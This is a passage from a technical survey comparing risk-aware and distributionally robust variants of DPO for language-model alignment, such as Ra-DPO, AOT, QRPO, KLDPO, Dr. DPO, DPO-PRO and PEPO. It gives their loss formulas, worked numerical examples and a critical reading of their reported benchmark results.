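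This measure does not cover randomness from disagreement among raters, errors in their judgments or differences between prompts. Nested risk would have a clearer role in conversations and tool use, where a user's reply or a tool's output can change the situation after the policy has generated its text.

### Ra-DPO's experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested Ra-DPO1 on IMDB movie reviews with GPT-2 Large. For Ra-DPO2, they trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH dataset. It contains 170,000 dialogues, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They first fine-tuned each reference model on the preferred responses. They set β = 0.1 in all DPO, TDPO and Ra-DPO runs and varied w from 0.3 to 0.9 in the HH experiments. The CVaR settings were 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99.

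The main measures were reward accuracy, the share of pairs that the implicit reward orders as the labelers did, and the KL divergence summed over tokens. On IMDB, Ra-DPO1 matched or exceeded TDPO's accuracy with lower KL divergence. On HH, Zhang and colleagues report that Ra-DPO2 almost always had higher accuracy and lower KL divergence. The differences in accuracy were small. Across the CVaR runs with the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the plotted averages lie between roughly 53% and 59%, where guessing would give 50%. Over three random seeds at w = 0.5, they describe Ra-DPO's accuracy as comparable to TDPO's and more stable, with consistently low KL divergence.

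Lower drift is the more consistent result, but drift is close to what the added term directly controls. A larger β would also reduce drift, and the experiments kept β fixed. Varying w shows part of the trade-off between accuracy and drift, but tuning β and comparing the methods at equal drift would be a better test.

They also evaluated models trained on HH with AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The table gives percentage win rates, first with a correction for response length and then without it. The reported margins are 0.4 to 0.6 points with the correction and 1.6 to 1.9 points without it.

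| Method | Corrected for length | Uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-DPO2 | 55.7 | 52.1 |
| Ra-DPO1 | 53.9 | 53.5 |
| TDPO1 | 53.0 | 51.9 |
| TDPO2 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| DPO | 44.7 | 51.1 |

The uncorrected win rates are too close to separate the methods. Ra-DPO2 leads TDPO2 by 3.5 points after the length correction, but the judge is questionable. The paper names a GPT-4 preview model as the opponent and bases the evaluation on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from OpenAssistant. If the Pythia model was the judge, it chose answers from models with at most 2.8 billion parameters over GPT-4's more than half the time, so its choices are weak evidence of better responses.

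None of these experiments measures the worst responses to a prompt, the CVaR of a reward, or the rate of harmful output. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Ra-DPO may not be fully effective at moderating harmful content, because it is designed to limit damage from moving away from the reference model. For safety, they suggest adding risk awareness to methods that model harm separately from helpfulness.

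A later method, *TLRS-DPO* (2026), uses "risk" to mean a score for each token, not a risk functional of a reward distribution. It reduces the weight of high-risk tokens in rejected responses, without training an additional model. This could stop a few unusual tokens from dominating an update. The method still learns from pairwise preferences, so reweighting the tokens does not show how strongly a dissenting rater objected.

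## Preference losses built on dominance, quantiles and worst-case weights

Ra-DPO changes DPO's loss token by token within each response. Other methods treat each response as a whole and change how the loss combines many responses or pairs. Several of these are described with terms such as "distributional" and "worst case", but the terms refer to different distributions, so the methods also differ in how they treat risk.

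### Dominance at every quantile

One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if its quantile is at least as high at every level. Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport*, build a loss on this condition and call the method AOT. The unpaired version takes n preferred responses and n rejected ones, which may answer different prompts. It computes their implicit rewards, sorts each list from lowest to highest, and minimizes

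(1/n) Σ h(u_(i) − v_(i)),

where u_(i) is the i-th lowest implicit reward among the preferred responses and v_(i) the i-th lowest among the rejected ones. The penalty h is large when the preferred list falls short. In their tests the logistic penalty, h(d) = log(1 + exp(−d)), worked better than two squared penalties. DPO applies the same function to each pair.

The table works through a batch of four. The last column is the weight with which the gradient widens each gap.

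| Rank | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | Penalty | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −1.6 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Highest | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The preferred responses have a higher mean than the rejected ones, 0.4 compared with −0.1, but they don't dominate them, because the lowest preferred response is 0.7 below the lowest rejected response. The row pairing these two responses contributes most to the update.

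Suppose the −1.6 response was originally paired with the one at 0.2, and the 0.9 response with the one at −0.9. DPO keeps those pairs and has an average loss of 0.69, while AOT's is 0.54. For a convex penalty, matching the lists in sorted order gives the lowest possible total, an optimal-transport result that gives the method its name. AOT's condition is weaker than DPO's. If every preferred response ranks above its own partner, the preferred list dominates, but it can also dominate when some pairs are in the wrong order. Here, raising −1.6 to −0.5 would make the preferred list dominate, although that response would still rank below its partner.

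The paired version instead sorts the policy's margins, log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)], and, separately, the reference policy's margins for the same pairs. The goal is for the policy's list to dominate the reference's. With the logistic penalty on β times each gap between margins at the same rank, this loss equals DPO's as long as both lists put the pairs in the same order, as they do at the start of training.

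If one distribution dominates another, each of its quantiles is at least as high. Its CVaR is then at least as high at every α, because CVaR at level α is the average of the quantiles below α, so dominance protects the lower tail without a choice of α. The mean and exponential utility with either sign of λ are also at least as high, but the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation may not be.

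Minimizing the loss only approximates dominance, and the penalty determines which shortfalls matter most. With a linear penalty, the gaps would add up to the difference in means and sorting would have no effect. The logistic penalty weights the largest shortfalls most heavily, whether they occur at the bottom or the top of the sorted lists, so AOT is not specifically averse to bad outcomes.

### What AOT sorts, and its results

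AOT's distribution pools the implicit rewards of dataset responses across prompts. A low value means that the policy has made a preferred response less likely, not that it has written a harmful one. A policy can also satisfy the dominance condition by making the rejected responses very unlikely, which does not limit harmful responses that are missing from the data. Pooling also hides prompts on which every answer is poor, because at the ordinary optimum the implicit reward is the true reward minus β log Z(x).

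Melnyk and colleagues trained Merlinite-7B, a variant of Mistral-7B, on more than 60,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They compared AOT with DPO and two related methods, IPO and KTO. IPO uses a squared-error loss on pairs, while KTO can learn from single responses labeled good or bad. The AlpacaEval column shows the win rate on 805 instructions, as judged by GPT-4. The other columns show benchmark scores for truthfulness and school mathematics.

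| Method | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
| KTO | 24.9 | 48.7 | 53.9 |
| DPO | 27.4 | 50.6 | 52.0 |
| IPO | 27.7 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| AOT, paired | 29.9 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| AOT, unpaired | 31.3 | 51.1 | 51.8 |

The unpaired version of AOT did best on AlpacaEval, even though the data came in pairs. With 805 questions, each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, so the unpaired version's 3.9-point lead over DPO is probably real, but the difference between the two AOT versions may be due to chance.

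Larger batches also helped, up to the hardware limit of 35 examples per processor. This fits the theory, in which the excess violation of dominance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. But a batch of 35 has only one or two responses in its worst 5%, so it provides little information about rare failures.

Melnyk and colleagues examine a tail by comparing implicit rewards on held-out pairs. AOT's rewards separated preferred from rejected responses by a wider margin than DPO's and KTO's did at every percentile. However, this is the same quantity AOT is trained on. The benchmarks measure average performance, so they do not show whether the policy's worst responses improved under an independent reward.

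### Replacing a reward with its quantile

DPO compares two responses so that the unknown constant Z(x) cancels. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, instead choose a reward for which the constant is known. Their method, QRPO, replaces a response's reward with its rank t, the share of the reference policy's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. When rewards are continuous and the reference policy writes the responses, t is uniform between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. The constant is then

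Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The optimal policy's log-ratio is t/β − log Z. Since both terms are known, a regression on single responses is enough:

loss = (t − β log Z − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])².

At β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so a response that scores above 77% of the reference policy's responses should keep its original probability. The best response should become 10 times as likely and the worst about 2,200 times less likely. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if the raw rewards were used instead and were normally distributed, a usable estimate of Z at this β would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

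QRPO needs a reward model or checker to score each training response and at least one response from the reference policy, so preference votes alone are not enough. These scores give each training response a fixed target. Matrenok and colleagues argue that this avoids a weakness of losses that only compare responses. Such losses often lower the probability of both responses in a pair, which can raise the probability of text outside the data.

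The distribution here is response-level, and a rank discards severity. If the worst response to a prompt scores −300 instead of −3, its target is the same. Ranks also limit what the policy can gain from an overrated response. In the earlier example of a judge that scores a bad response +1 and good ones 0, ordinary training at β = 0.1 raised the share of bad responses from 1% to 99.6%. Under QRPO the good responses have rank 0.99 and the bad ones rank 1, so the optimal policy gives a bad response only 1.1% of the time. But the calculation is identical for a verifiable reward when 1% of answers are correct, and the optimal policy would raise that success rate only to 1.1%. (With so few reward values the ranks are not uniform, and Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate constant for such cases.)

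### Choosing a risk attitude by transforming the rank

A trainer can replace t with another function f(t). The normalizing constant becomes ∫₀¹ exp(f(t)/β) dt, which is the same for all prompts and needs computing only once. The shape of f determines which parts of the reference distribution the policy avoids or favors. For example, f(t) = 4 min(t, 0.25) distinguishes only among the worst quarter of responses. Up to an additive constant, it equals the transformed CVaR reward at α = 0.25 with the threshold fixed at the reference policy's 0.25-quantile.

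The table shows how often the optimal policy writes responses from the worst and best quarters of the reference distribution.

| f(t) | β | Worst quarter | Best quarter | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.1 | 0.05% | 91.8% | 1.30 |
| log t | 0.1 | 0.00002% | 95.8% | 1.49 |
| 4 min(t, 0.25) | 0.1 | 3.2% | 32.3% | 0.22 |
| t | 0.40 | 7.8% | 50.4% | 0.22 |

The last two rows have the same KL divergence. At that divergence, the capped function more than halves the rate of bad responses but also produces fewer excellent ones. The logarithm gives exactly the distribution of the best of N = 1/β + 1 responses, or 11 in this case.

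Matrenok and colleagues prove that for small enough β, every strictly increasing f with a finite value at t = 1 leads to the same optimal policy. Intuitively, nearly all the probability then lies close to the top rank, where only the slope of f matters, and changing the slope acts like changing β. So when β is small, the choice of a strictly increasing f has little lasting effect on the policy's attitude to risk. The result does not cover the capped function, which is flat at the top. In their preliminary experiments, log t did slightly worse than t, and they leave the wider study of transformations to future work.

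A risk-averse f also needs more reference responses than they used. They sampled between 1 and 20 per prompt. With one, the estimated rank is either 0 or 1, so the average of f is linear in the true rank, and any finite f behaves like f(t) = t apart from a scale and a constant. With three, the capped function depends only on whether a response scored below all of them.

Their experiments use f(t) = t. They trained 225 models per method and used validation data to select the best. The baselines were DPO, SimPO (which corrects the implicit reward for length) and REBEL (which fits differences in reward). The first four columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 8B and Mistral 7B models trained on the Magpie-Air or UltraFeedback data. The last column gives the percentage of LeetCode test cases that a Llama 8B model's programs passed.

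| Method | Llama, Magpie | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie | Mistral, UltraFeedback | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 42.1 | 38.8 | 30.2 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 22.3 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 32.7 |

QRPO was first or tied for first in every column, but its lead was clear mainly for Llama on UltraFeedback. That model's uncorrected win rate was 65.6%, far above its corrected 49.8%, which suggests that it wrote long answers. This is in tension with Matrenok and colleagues' finding that QRPO is less prone to length bias than DPO and SimPO. These results and the accompanying reward-model scores are all averages, so they don't show whether the worst responses improved.

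### Exponential weights on training pairs

Distributionally robust optimization trains a model on the least favorable data distribution within some distance of the observed one. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply this idea to preference pairs. Let ℓ_i be the DPO loss on pair i, and let p_i be the weight on that pair. If KL divergence measures the distance from equal weights, the least favorable weights maximize

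Σ p_i ℓ_i − τ Σ p_i log(n p_i),

where τ depends on the size of the allowed set. At the maximum, ℓ_i − τ log p_i must be the same for every pair, so p_i is proportional to exp(ℓ_i/τ), the same kind of weight that DRTO gives to spans of a response. Xu and colleagues' method, KLDPO, sets τ directly, computes these weights for each batch and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, derive a method called Dr. DPO from the same kind of KL set. Both losses have the form

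−(1/λ) log E[exp(−λℓ)],

which is minus the exponential utility of −ℓ, the log-probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the recorded choice. KLDPO has λ = −1/τ and is risk-averse. Dr. DPO has a positive λ, with a default of 1, and is risk-seeking. Wu and colleagues describe their method as optimizing against the worst case, but their formula maximizes the log-probability over reweightings, which selects the most favorable one.

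The sign of λ strongly affects how much each pair contributes to the gradient. The table shows how the total gradient weight is split among four pairs with implicit-reward gaps of 2, 1, 0 and −2, at λ = 1 for Dr. DPO and λ = −1 for KLDPO. A negative gap means that the policy disagrees with the label.

| Gap | Loss | DPO | Dr. DPO | KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.13 | 7% | 16% | 2% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 15% | 30% | 4% |
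| 0 | 0.69 | 28% | 38% | 11% |
| −2 | 2.13 | 50% | 16% | 83% |

The published KLDPO runs used τ between 0.005 and 0.1, far more extreme than the values in the table. At τ = 0.005, a pair whose loss is 0.05 higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight, so the update may depend almost entirely on one pair per batch.

Xu and colleagues also propose a Wasserstein version, WDPO. A KL set contains only reweightings of the examples in the dataset, while a Wasserstein set also includes distributions in which the examples themselves have changed slightly. WDPO approximates this by penalizing the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input data, which discourages policies whose loss would rise quickly if the data shifted.

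### Risk over examples is not risk over rewards

A high DPO loss means that the policy disagrees with a preference label, but it doesn't measure how bad either response is. Suppose the policy misranks two harmless poems and, on another prompt, correctly ranks a safe reply above a dangerous one with a gap of 2. KLDPO puts more weight on the poems, even if the policy still gives the dangerous reply once in a thousand samples. The spread in its losses combines differences between prompts, pairs and raters, and the risk it addresses is predicting preference labels inaccurately.

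The main objection to KLDPO is that mislabeled pairs also have high losses. If the pair with a gap of −2 is mislabeled, KLDPO puts 83% of the gradient weight on that mistake. Dr. DPO reduces the weight of high-loss pairs, but it can't distinguish a wrong label from a correct one that the policy has yet to learn, so it can also reduce the weight of genuine minority preferences and rare safety failures.

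Xu and colleagues don't answer the objection directly. They frame the problem as deployment to people whose preferences differ from those of the training population, and in that case the underrepresented pairs are the ones to emphasize. WDPO reduces the effect of mislabeled pairs but doesn't eliminate it. A mislabeled pair still contributes a steeper gradient to the penalty, but without KLDPO's exponential growth.

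The experiments follow the two framings. Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues and randomly flipped labels in some runs. Accuracy in the table is the share of test pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly, and the win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's response to the dataset's preferred one. The rDPO baseline corrects the loss for label noise.

| Method | Accuracy, no flips | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
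|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO stayed closer to the reference policy than DPO did (KL divergence of 7.96 versus 8.32), so its gain did not come from moving further away. However, its win rate was 5 points higher with flipped labels than without, which is hard to explain and suggests that the win rates are noisy. On Llama2-13B, Dr. DPO won 63.7% of comparisons and DPO won 59.1%.

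Xu and colleagues tested DPO and two robust methods, KLDPO and WDPO, under shifts in preference. In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on labels that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then evaluated it with rewards that increasingly favored anger. DPO's reward fell sharply, while KLDPO's and WDPO's stayed stable. In another, they trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of objectives from a reward model and evaluated it on five objectives, three of them absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. These tests measure performance under unfavorable evaluation criteria, so they fit the purpose of robustness better than an ordinary win rate does, but each score is still an average over responses.

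On IFEval, a standard benchmark for following precise instructions, KLDPO scored 0.74 and DPO 0.55 with a 3-billion-parameter model. With 8 billion parameters and τ = 0.01, KLDPO scored 0.75 on IFEval and DPO 0.62. On mathematics, KLDPO scored 0.22 and DPO 0.03, but on a multistep reasoning test KLDPO scored 0.36 and DPO 0.44. DPO's mathematics score suggests that its training damaged the model. The comparison omits the models' scores before DPO or KLDPO training, so some of KLDPO's advantage may come from doing less damage.

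### Uncertainty about the vote share

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, criticize the earlier methods for hedging against changes in the whole data distribution, including prompts and responses that hardly ever occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves the weights of the pairs alone and treats only the preference probability as uncertain. If a share q of raters prefers the first response, the true share p may lie anywhere that satisfies

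(p − q)² ≤ ρ q(1 − q),

where ρ sets the size of the range. The loss uses whichever p in this range is worst for the current policy. That is always an endpoint, on the side that contradicts the policy's ranking, so the calculation adds almost no cost.

The losses for the two possible labels differ by the implicit-reward gap u. So unless the worst-case share reaches its limit of 0 or 1, DPO-PRO's loss is DPO's loss plus √(ρq(1 − q)) |u|. The added term penalizes strong preferences, most heavily when raters are evenly split. In the earlier example, four of five raters prefer B and DPO fits a gap of 1.39. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case share for a policy that favors B is 0.67, and the fitted gap falls to 0.72. If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β = 0.1, the trained policy produces B about 1,400 times as often as A, compared with about a million times under DPO. At the same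 ρ, the fitted gap is zero for any pair with a vote share between 35% and 65%.

DPO-PRO is thus averse to uncertainty about the votes. It moves the policy toward the reference policy's odds and never toward the response that avoids serious harm, because a vote share doesn't record how strongly the fifth rater objected. With a single binary label, q is 0 or 1, which leaves no range, so the method reduces to DPO. It also doesn't give mislabeled pairs extra weight, but it needs several votes, a model's estimated probabilities or artificially softened labels to identify uncertain labels.

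Kim and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on UltraFeedback. They took the preference probabilities from a reward model and mixed in a percentage of reversed preferences. The table shows how often that reward model scored the generated response above the dataset's preferred one.

| Method | No noise | 30% reversed | 60% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
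| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

The DPO-PRO paper states that its method beats the baselines at every noise level on this kind of measure, but both baselines did better at 30% noise. At 60%, the data favor the worse response in every pair. All the vote shares then lie between 40% and 60%, so with ρ = 0.1 the best fit to every pair is a gap of zero. DPO-PRO's lead at 60% therefore shows the benefit of ignoring misleading data more than an ability to learn from it.

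In a second test, Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions for allocating health workers' calls in a maternal health program. With 30% noise in the training data, DPO-PRO won 63.9% of comparisons and DPO won 45.0%. Without noise, DPO-PRO won 35.3% and DPO won 55.0%. DPO-PRO should not improve by 29 points when its training data get worse, so these figures need replication. Kim and colleagues report win rates and average rewards but no measure of the lower tail.

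### Pessimism about the reward itself

PEPO, an ensemble method from Barla and colleagues, addresses another kind of uncertainty, which is error in the reward estimates due to limited data. DPO will favor a response even if it looks slightly better than its rival only because few comparisons involve it. PEPO trains L policies on separate parts of the data and uses the lowest of their reward estimates, which is equivalent to CVaR over the ensemble at α = 1/L.

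Each policy also trains with a more cautious loss, −log σ(u + s), where u is the implicit-reward gap in favor of the winner and s is a positive shift. With the shift, a smaller gap is enough to explain a given vote. In the five-rater example, s = 0.5 lowers the fitted gap from 1.39 to 1.13. The shift can be larger for pairs a policy is less certain about, but it made little difference within the range Barla and colleagues tried, and the number of policies mattered more. According to their theory, the ensemble should be the smallest one that still makes the lowest estimate reliably pessimistic, because every additional policy leaves less data for the others.

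For a finite set of prompts and responses, PEPO can provably compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. DPO's guarantee requires data that cover every policy it might choose. Earlier pessimistic variants of DPO also avoid that requirement, but they require the distribution that produced the responses, or a policy close to it. Trainers often don't have this information. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from proprietary models whose probabilities are not public.

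Like the reward-model ensembles described earlier, PEPO does not penalize rater disagreement, because all its policies are trained on roughly the same split vote. Its guarantee also concerns the mean true reward minus the KL penalty. PEPO uses cautious estimates to achieve a better average, so its optimum can still be a response that is usually excellent and occasionally terrible, if the data show that its mean reward is high.
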